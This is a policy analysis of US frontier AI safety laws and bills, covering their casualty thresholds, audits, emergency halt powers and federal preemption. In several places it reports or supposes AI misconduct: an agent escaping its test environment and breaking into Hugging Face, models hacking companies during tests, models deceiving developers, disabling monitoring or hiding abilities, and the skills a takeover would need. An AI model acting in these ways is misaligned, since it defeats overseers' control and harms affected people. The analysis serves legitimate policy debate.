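Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions and thresholds closely match those in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

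The main novelty is that from 2028 a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. California had considered audits earlier, though. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026. One version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but amendments in September 2025 removed the requirement.

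OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed SB 315 as one of the strongest laws of its kind, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Both measures included independent audits, so audits alone can't explain the company's opposition in 2024. SB 1047 also had a release ban and a duty of reasonable care, which would have let a court judge whether a company had been careful enough.

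| Law or bill | Threshold | Listed causes | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" or, for most causes, $500 million in damage | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime; comparable grave harms | Take reasonable care; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
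| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed (2025) | 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | CBRN weapons; autonomous crime | Adopt safeguards; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53, California (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | CBRN weapons; autonomous cyberattack or crime; evading control | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation |
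| RAISE Act, New York, as amended (2026) | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours | Lower than in the first version |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

Crowell & Moring argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since Congress seems unlikely to legislate soon. If so, the definition California's drafters chose in late summer 2025 now matters well beyond the state.

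### Where 50 and $1 billion came from

The record does not appear to explain the choice of 50 people or $1 billion. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives a reason for each listed cause but not for either number. It also lists thirteen ways amendments had narrowed the bill since the committee last voted on it. The list understandably omits the halving of the casualty threshold, which widened the bill. The committee's synopsis describes the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", although serious injuries count too.

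SB 1047 set a threshold of $500 million in damage but gave no number of casualties. New York's bill and the July draft of SB 53 both used about 100 people and $1 billion. They also share the unusual phrase "rights in money or property", so the drafters probably borrowed from one another. California then cut 100 people to 50 but kept the $1 billion. If the two figures had come from a common formula, such as a value for each life, halving one would have meant halving the other. The lower number may have been a concession to supporters while nearly everything else in the bill was being scaled back, but that is a guess.

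SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million threshold with inflation each year. SB 53 has no such clause, so its $1 billion threshold will represent a smaller real loss as prices rise.

### Too low for extinction, too high for a warning

People who worry about existential risk can object that a threshold of 50 casualties is far removed from a threat to all of the roughly eight billion people alive. The law uses the same term for a bad chemical accident and the end of humanity, and applies the same duties and maximum fine to both. A developer could assess only scenarios in which a few hundred people die and never consider whether its model might contribute to an unrecoverable catastrophe. The act allows a framework to use several tiers of threshold, but doesn't require them.

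A threshold of more than 50 deaths also covers human extinction, without requiring anyone to agree that extinction is possible. Groups that exist largely because of that risk seem to have accepted this approach. The committee's list of supporters for SB 53 includes the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory, along with trade unions, children's advocates and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The same coalition probably would not have supported a bill about extinction. The single-incident rule is a bigger problem for the existential risk groups than the death threshold, because it can exclude a slow loss of human control.

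Most of SB 53 applies before anyone is hurt, because its duties to assess, plan and disclose cover the risk of an event with 50 casualties. The opposite complaint, that the law takes effect only after those casualties and so comes too late, is therefore mostly mistaken. But a developer that expects its model to cause at most 30 deaths has no duty under the act to plan for them, and an employee who warns of those deaths cannot rely on the act's protection for reporting a catastrophic risk.

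The complaint is a strong one for incident reports, which are supposed to provide early warning. The 2025 amendments limited several kinds of incident to cases of actual harm. The July draft made a loss of control reportable if it damaged property, but the enacted law requires death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so SB 53 would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered more incidents. Both required a report when a model acted on its own initiative or important controls failed, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to five would not close this gap, because it comes from the words "death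 or bodily injury".

Legislators knew of the dilemma. The July analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from 30 countries, which warned that early measures may prove unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared". California weakened a duty to report near misses, even though such a duty would be an easy way to get that evidence.

### Complying without reducing the risk

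The most serious criticism of SB 53 is that a developer can obey it and do very little about catastrophic risk. The September analysis calls the bill "very light-touch" and says it prescribes no particular standards, but developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce the risk. A company could set its danger thresholds so high that no model ever reaches them, and still comply by following its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of the act, state that the intention is "to create more transparency" and that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care", which SB 1047 would have made a legal duty.

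Anthropic, the only frontier developer that supported the bill, answered this in a letter that the committee reproduces. Large companies already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but as competition grows, each will be tempted to cut back its safety work and disclose less about it. The law reduces that temptation by requiring every large developer to keep publishing and letting the state fine one that departs from its own framework. Anthropic also preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" it blamed for SB 1047's problems. The committee also drew a comparison with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. If AI developers must publish what they find, legislators will have better information for writing stricter rules later.

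This is a good argument for passing SB 53 rather than nothing, but a weaker one for the claim that the law reduces the risk it names, since a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. How much publication restrains companies depends on whether customers, journalists and legislators read the documents and react. The argument also suits Anthropic's interests. The company said the bill would formalise what it already did, so compliance would cost it little.

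Business groups objected that the law was too strict. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the committee that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, that a company might not know all the facts of an incident within 15 days, and that developers should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The request for flexibility on incidents is reasonable, and the act partly meets it by letting developers amend a report later. The complaint about the fine is less persuasive, because $1 million is the maximum and the act ties the amount to the violation's severity.

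A more practical weakness, according to the law firm Akerman, is that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Whistleblowers may help, but SB 53 protects only employees who work on these risks, and late amendments removed protections for contractors. Illinois's audits address the problem directly, and they will also reach developers based in California because the same few companies have to comply in all three states.

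An auditor in Illinois can establish only whether a developer followed its own framework, for example by running the tests it calls for. Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which requires a company to tell investors the truth about its shares but allows it to sell bad ones. If a developer's framework permits release after a failed test, and the developer releases the model, the auditor will have to report that the developer complied.

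## Bills in Congress that would set a national definition

The most detailed frontier AI bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), uses California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would require much the same disclosures as SB 53 but would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing or using a model. Anthropic has drafted a bill that uses the same thresholds for a court-ordered halt. Other bills name incidents or capabilities instead of setting numerical thresholds. None of these bills has become law.

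### Two versions of one definition

The first version appeared on 4 June 2026 in a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the sponsors then split the package among House committees. They put the rules on frontier models in a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

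| Element | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same | The same |
| Events | A single incident | No such limit | A single incident |
| Model's part in the harm | Materially contributes | Harm is "a result of" what the model does | Materially contributes |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Help with CBRN weapons that is not publicly available | The same, plus cyber weapons |
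| Lost share value | Excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |

Most of the changes between June and July brought the definition closer to California's. A series of smaller thefts by a model would probably have met the June threshold if the losses totaled more than $1 billion. Under the July bill, as under SB 53, the developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident.

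Adding cyber weapons makes the July bill broader than California's law, which probably doesn't cover cyberattacks that people direct from start to finish. The FRONTIER Act covers help with a cyber weapon no matter who directs the attack, as long as the help isn't publicly available. But it doesn't define "cyber weapon", so a developer could argue that a list of weaknesses in a hospital's software isn't one.

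Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act never mentions extinction and covers it only as a case of more than 50 deaths.

### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as SB 53 does. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that number but not lower it. This is odd, because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to take account of better algorithms, which let companies build equally capable models with less computing. If a company trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the model would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold, but the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to change the law to cover it.

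The heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer must meet the revenue and spending tests in the table. A "very large" one must have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same three years. Counting spending is an improvement on SB 53, because a company that spent $3 billion on AI and earned $60 million would count as large. But because a developer must pass both tests, a laboratory that raised $20 billion and planned to sell nothing until it had built a far more capable system would have few duties beyond incident reports. People worried about existential risk might most want to watch that kind of company.

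### Outside judgement of the risk

The bill would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Loss of control would count as an incident even if it hurt nobody, whereas California's law counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but it would very probably have required OpenAI to report the agent that broke into Hugging Face.

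Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit of their compliance. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would make it harder for a company to adopt thresholds that no model could reach. The fine for breaking these rules is up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June draft's daily fines already went well beyond the state laws, which cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million.

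A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, and with access to unredacted records, the organisation would judge whether the developer's framework was good enough, whereas an auditor in Illinois can say only whether a company followed its framework.

The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This standard does distinguish extinction from a smaller disaster, because the size of the harm counts. An assessor who multiplied probability by deaths would require much more mitigation for a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone than for a one-in-ten chance of killing 60 people.

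The bill's weakness is that it doesn't explain how to weigh deaths against anticipated benefits. A developer could predict very large benefits, such as cures for cancer or decades of faster economic growth. If an assessor accepted those predictions, almost any risk short of extinction might seem worth taking. The assessor might even accept a risk of extinction if its estimated probability was low enough, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate that probability.

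An adverse assessment wouldn't stop a release by itself. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The Under Secretary's regulations could make corrections mandatory in some circumstances, which the bill leaves to be defined later. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

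The developer chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest. It also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified prove inadequately safe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill protects a licensed assessor, even a careless one, from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

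### The power to stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has two stages:

- A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. If the danger is too urgent, the Secretary can act without giving the company notice or a chance to fix the problem first.
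- A final order lasts 90 days and needs a written finding based on facts. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding each time.

The company can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims against a provisional one. A federal court in Washington can then set the final order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring ten years in prison. Orders normally extend to modified copies of the model and to later models trained substantially on its output, so a company couldn't avoid one by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

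The bill is unclear about when the Secretary could halt a model. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of future harm. Read literally, the risk must be present or impending, but the harm could be years away, so the Secretary could halt any model that poses a catastrophic risk today. A company would argue that "imminent" must add something, and that the deaths themselves must be near. Both readings are plausible, but the second would give the Secretary a much narrower power.

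Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still act on other grounds. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration had lifted export controls on two Anthropic models by the beginning of July 2026, after a standoff. If the bill had been law and the controls had rested substantially on imminent catastrophic risk, Anthropic could have asked a court to declare them unenforceable.

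### Why disclosure and a halt strain the same words

In a disclosure law, a broad definition requires some extra analysis from a company. If testers estimate a 2% chance each year that a model will help someone kill more than 50 people, the company can publish a summary of that assessment under SB 53 and proceed with the model. It doesn't much matter whether a court would call 2% "material", because describing a doubtful risk takes little effort.

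The same estimate would put the Secretary of Commerce in a much harder position. Section 8 would let the Secretary take a product away from hundreds of millions of users if 2% is material, but would give the Secretary no power to act if it isn't. The company would have good reason to contest the point, and an official who fears losing at a hearing may wait for better evidence, which in the case of biological weapons might be the attack itself.

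The single threshold makes this worse. A 2% chance of killing 60 people comes to 1.2 expected deaths, while a 2% chance of killing everyone comes to 160 million. Halting a model on much weaker evidence would be sensible in the second case. The verification standard takes magnitude into account, but the finding required for an emergency order does not. An official could interpret "material" on a sliding scale, but the bill doesn't require it.

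Sharing a definition also affects how honestly companies report risk. A company that admits to a catastrophic risk under SB 53 gets some bad publicity. If the same admission could justify an order shutting down its main product, the company would have a strong incentive to conclude that the risk fell just short of the definition. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by sending outside assessors into the largest companies, but smaller frontier developers would still make the first judgement themselves.

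Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, which emerged in October 2026, raises the same problem. It uses California's numbers to define an "enumerated risk", and a court could order a halt only if there was such a risk. The government would therefore have to persuade a judge first, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order and defend it later. Requiring a court order protects companies better against politically motivated halts, but it could delay the response if a model was copying itself onto other computers.

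The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company had already called for this power. At the time, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk, so it had an obvious reason to trust judges more than officials, but that doesn't make the safeguard a bad one.

The choice of numbers is harder to defend. California's legislators left no explanation of why 50 casualties should trigger a duty to publish, and there is even less support for using that figure as grounds for stopping a model. The strongest argument for reusing it is that developers already assess these risks under state law, so the government and the court would start with familiar terms and existing evidence.

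### Bills that name incidents or capabilities

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to assess advanced AI and inform federal oversight. Hawley called it "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). The incidents the bill names include loss of control and weaponisation by an adversary, with no minimum number of deaths. The lack of a minimum suits an evaluation programme, because testers can observe a model trying to disable its own monitoring but can't observe how many people it would eventually have killed.

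Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require leading developers to report incidents and to be technically able to slow, suspend or shut down their models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against systems that might cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

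The duty to build a shutdown mechanism is useful because it doesn't require anyone to predict a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary order a halt but doesn't expressly require companies to prepare for one.

The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing. This is reasonable because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and a company shouldn't have to file a report every time they succeed. But OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation for which OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off, and Anthropic's models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A broad reading of the exclusion would leave out these incidents, which made the bill topical. The exclusion should cover only what happens inside the test environment. The FRONTIER Act is more careful. It exempts only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and has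 no testing exception for loss of control.

Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act also starts from incidents. This is the natural choice for a reporting law, because near misses are most useful to know about before anyone dies, and a casualty threshold would exclude them.

The American AI Security Act names capabilities instead. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release, so that it could look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30 more, and developers could generally release a model only if they followed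 its recommendations.

When a bill names a capability, the government can test for it and act on the result. But the bill's list, as MeriTalk describes it, doesn't include evading human control. A model might pass the review because it was poor at chemistry and still be very good at deceiving its developer. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the protection would depend on how many qualified testers the government can hire.

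### Which state laws would survive

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal *floor* leaves stricter state laws in force, while a *ceiling* displaces them too. Preemption is one of the main attractions of a federal bill for companies that must otherwise comply with several state laws, but it is many state legislators' main reason to oppose one.

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people used the models, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The Business Software Alliance supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and other groups criticised its preemption clause. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove preemption (Axios, *Trahan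 faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but he too objected to its sweeping preemption, which he judged would make the draft do more harm than good. His argument is persuasive because the draft's protections would have expired after three years, and by then states would have lost three years of experience with their own laws.

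The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption clause to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that risk, and incident reporting. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, who called the revised bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and welcomed the narrower preemption. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, is more critical. States would lose less authority than under the draft, but they might lose it permanently because the July clause has no expiry date.

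Two of the three subjects depend on the term "catastrophic risk", so its definition helps determine what states may regulate as well as what companies must do. The table shows how the July text might apply to hypothetical state laws.

| A state law requires developers to | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish plans for preventing weapons attacks that could kill 1,000 people | Displaced | The danger fits the federal definition |
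| Publish plans for preventing accidents that could kill at most 40 people | Survives | The harm is below the threshold |
| Publish plans for a gradual loss of human control | Probably survives | There is no single incident |
| Publish the weapons risk of a small biological design tool | Probably survives | The federal definition covers only frontier models |
| Report a loss of control that hurts nobody | Displaced | The clause on incident reports has no casualty threshold |
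| Refuse to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties | May survive | This is not a duty to disclose, audit or report |

Some of the results are perverse. A state could require plans for the smaller disaster but not the larger one. It could perhaps revive the release ban from SB 1047 while losing the much milder SB 53. Courts might prevent that, since they can also strike down a state law that obstructs a federal law's purpose, but the bill's text doesn't settle the question.

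Advocates of strict regulation therefore face a tradeoff. If they persuade Congress to widen the definition, perhaps by removing the single-incident rule, federal duties will cover more dangers, but states will lose the power to regulate disclosure and auditing for those dangers. A narrow definition leaves more to the states, but people in a state that does nothing will have no protection from the dangers the definition leaves out.

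It is also unclear whether the clause covers existing laws. It bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that SB 53's obligations aren't new because they predate the clause. The sponsors plainly intend to cover existing laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets. A court might give that summary some weight, but Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

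### Trahan's November revision

Trahan published a revised summary on 19 November 2026 that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The new version would preempt only less stringent state laws and expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

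A federal floor would remove most of the perverse results in the table, because states could always require more. But courts would have to decide what counts as more. New York's first RAISE Act set a casualty threshold of 100, which is weaker than the federal threshold of 50, but it also banned some releases, which is much stricter than requiring a published report. Courts could avoid deciding which law was stricter overall by comparing them one provision at a time.

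Politico also reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that companies would have to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. The term means AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors, with few people involved. These duties matter for anyone worried about loss of control, since a company might be the last to notice that its systems were improving faster than its staff could check them. The July bill already covers internal use, but through the definition of catastrophic risk. A rule that named recursive self-improvement itself could apply before anyone had established a material chance of 50 casualties. It would need a clear test of how little human involvement triggers it, because programmers at every frontier company already use AI to write code.

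### The White House and the new Congress

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws more consistently than federal ones. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill with the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 was "unfixable". The bill, written by Republican Doug Fiefia, had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

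The White House's position has shifted somewhat. In the spring it told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. President Trump's order of 2 June then set up the voluntary scheme for early government access to models, but expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance under it. Lau and colleagues report that by July the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models. The FRONTIER Act conflicts with the spring position because it would let a new Under Secretary make binding rules. Its emergency orders also go far beyond voluntary testing.

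Congress has reason to be cautious about preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office still presents a uniform national standard as one of the FRONTIER Act's main benefits in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. If Trahan's floor replaces that standard, Republican support may be harder to find.

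The November 2026 elections strengthened her position. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they take control in January. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably advance its own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. Her revision looks like an attempt to make the two the same.

Democrats still can't pass a law without Republican votes. They would normally need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

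Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Republican leader John Thune were working on another AI safety bill. Sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, possibly with a different definition.

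## The bill to ban artificial superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone in the United States from building an AI system that can destroy or disempower humanity, or one that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Someone who builds a system that meets the bill's definition could go to prison, whereas the 2022 Act uses its definition of existential risk only to specify what officials should study.

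### The ban, the pause and the penalties

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. It would cover developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligent system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The EU AI Act uses the same threshold to trigger extra duties rather than a pause.

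Full staffing is an odd condition for ending a pause, since few government departments ever fill every post. A President who supported the pause could prolong it by leaving jobs empty, and one who opposed it could hire quickly and write weak rules. In their summary, the sponsors use the looser phrase "up and running", which would be easier to satisfy but also easier to dispute.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before release. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

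Certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the law. Companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets. They could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that dissolves a company and permanently ends its business.

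### Better than which humans?

The bill defines a superintelligence as a system that meets either a performance test or a takeover test. The wording of both tests changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar published the earlier wording in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the release that accompanied the bill.

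| Element | Announced 3 September | Introduced 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance test | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks | Exceeds human performance across most domains |
| Takeover test | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Example of a takeover | Overthrowing or undermining the US government | Overthrowing the federal government |
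| Systems that fall short | Count if they "can easily be modified" to pass the performance test | Not mentioned in the release |

The earlier performance test would have covered human-level AI, because a system could meet it by merely equalling people over a broad range of tasks. Researchers normally call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for something stronger. With that test, the bill might have banned a product that went on sale the day Sanders announced it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI released its model Astra that day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

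Replacing "match or exceed" with "exceeds", and "a broad range" with "most", fixes part of this, but neither version specifies which humans the system must outperform. Suppose testers give a model 100 varied mental tasks, and it does better than a typical adult on 85, a typical professional in the relevant field on 60, and the best living specialist on 20.

| Comparison | Tasks on which the model wins | Wording of 3 September | Wording of 23 September |
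|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | 85 | Banned | Banned |
| Typical professional | 60 | Banned | Banned |
| Best living specialist | 20 | Arguable | Allowed |

Whether a model is a lawful product or a serious crime therefore depends on a comparison that the definition leaves out. If the comparison is with a typical adult, a prosecutor could argue that some chatbots already in use qualify as superintelligence. Sanders seems to intend the strictest reading, since he described superintelligence on X as a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". But a court would give a social media post little weight against the words of a statute.

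His description also implies that the mind must be both smarter than any human and able to escape control. The bill's performance test has no condition about control or danger, so it would ban a system that followed every instruction and was used to design medicines, if that system was also better than people at most other things. The test would not ban a specialised drug-discovery model, because it is good at only one kind of work. Casar told reporters that he was excited about medical breakthroughs from AI, and under this test they would have to come from specialised models.

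Counting domains is another difficulty. Mathematics could be one domain or twenty, and a model that excels at algebra, geometry and statistics but fails at managing people would be superhuman in a much larger share of domains if each branch of mathematics counted separately. *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article on such proposals, gives the usual meaning of superintelligence as AI that surpasses human abilities in "nearly all" domains. That phrase has the same counting problem but is harder to exploit, because a system with several large gaps would not meet the definition under almost any list of domains.

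### A model that becomes illegal later

Without the phrase "can easily be modified", a company could train a superintelligent system, add a restriction that made it perform badly at half its tasks, and legally sell it to customers who would quickly remove the restriction. President Biden's executive order used a similar phrase to cover models that users could easily make dangerous. The September release doesn't repeat the phrase, though the bill itself may keep it.

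The phrase would also create uncertainty, because a change that is easy for OpenAI, with its engineers and data centres, may be impossible for a university. It is unclear whether modification means only further training, or includes giving a model better tools, letting it work longer on each problem, or connecting a thousand copies. Most awkwardly, a modification can become easy after a model's release. If researchers published a cheap new training method in 2028, a model released lawfully in 2027 might suddenly meet the legal definition of superintelligence, and everyone who had downloaded a copy would possess a prohibited system. The recklessness requirement would protect people who had never heard of the method, but it might not protect those who knew about it and kept their copies.

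### Proving that a system could take over

The takeover test comes closest to naming existential risk in Bostrom's full sense. Like the 2022 Act, it covers destruction, but it also covers a permanent loss of human control in which everybody survives. The example of overthrowing the federal government makes it even broader, because a coup in one country need not disempower the rest of humanity. Dropping "undermining" was sensible, because a model that wrote persuasive propaganda against the government could count as undermining it, and banning such a model would raise serious free-speech problems.

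Nobody can test directly for this capability without risking the outcome the bill is meant to prevent. Testers would have to measure a model's component skills, such as hacking, persuasion, copying itself to other computers and deceiving its supervisors, and then judge whether together they would enable a takeover. A model might score highly on all four and still fail to take over, because it couldn't sustain a plan for months or because someone noticed and cut the power. It might also hide its abilities during the tests.

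Planning is easier to examine than execution, because testers can ask for a plan and have experts look for flaws in it. Whether a system could carry out the plan also depends on outside conditions, such as how well power grids and military networks are defended, how many computers the system could run on and how many people would help it. A model might therefore pose such a danger to a poorly defended country but not to a well-defended one. Its ability to carry out a plan may also differ between one copy and a group, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face together suggest.

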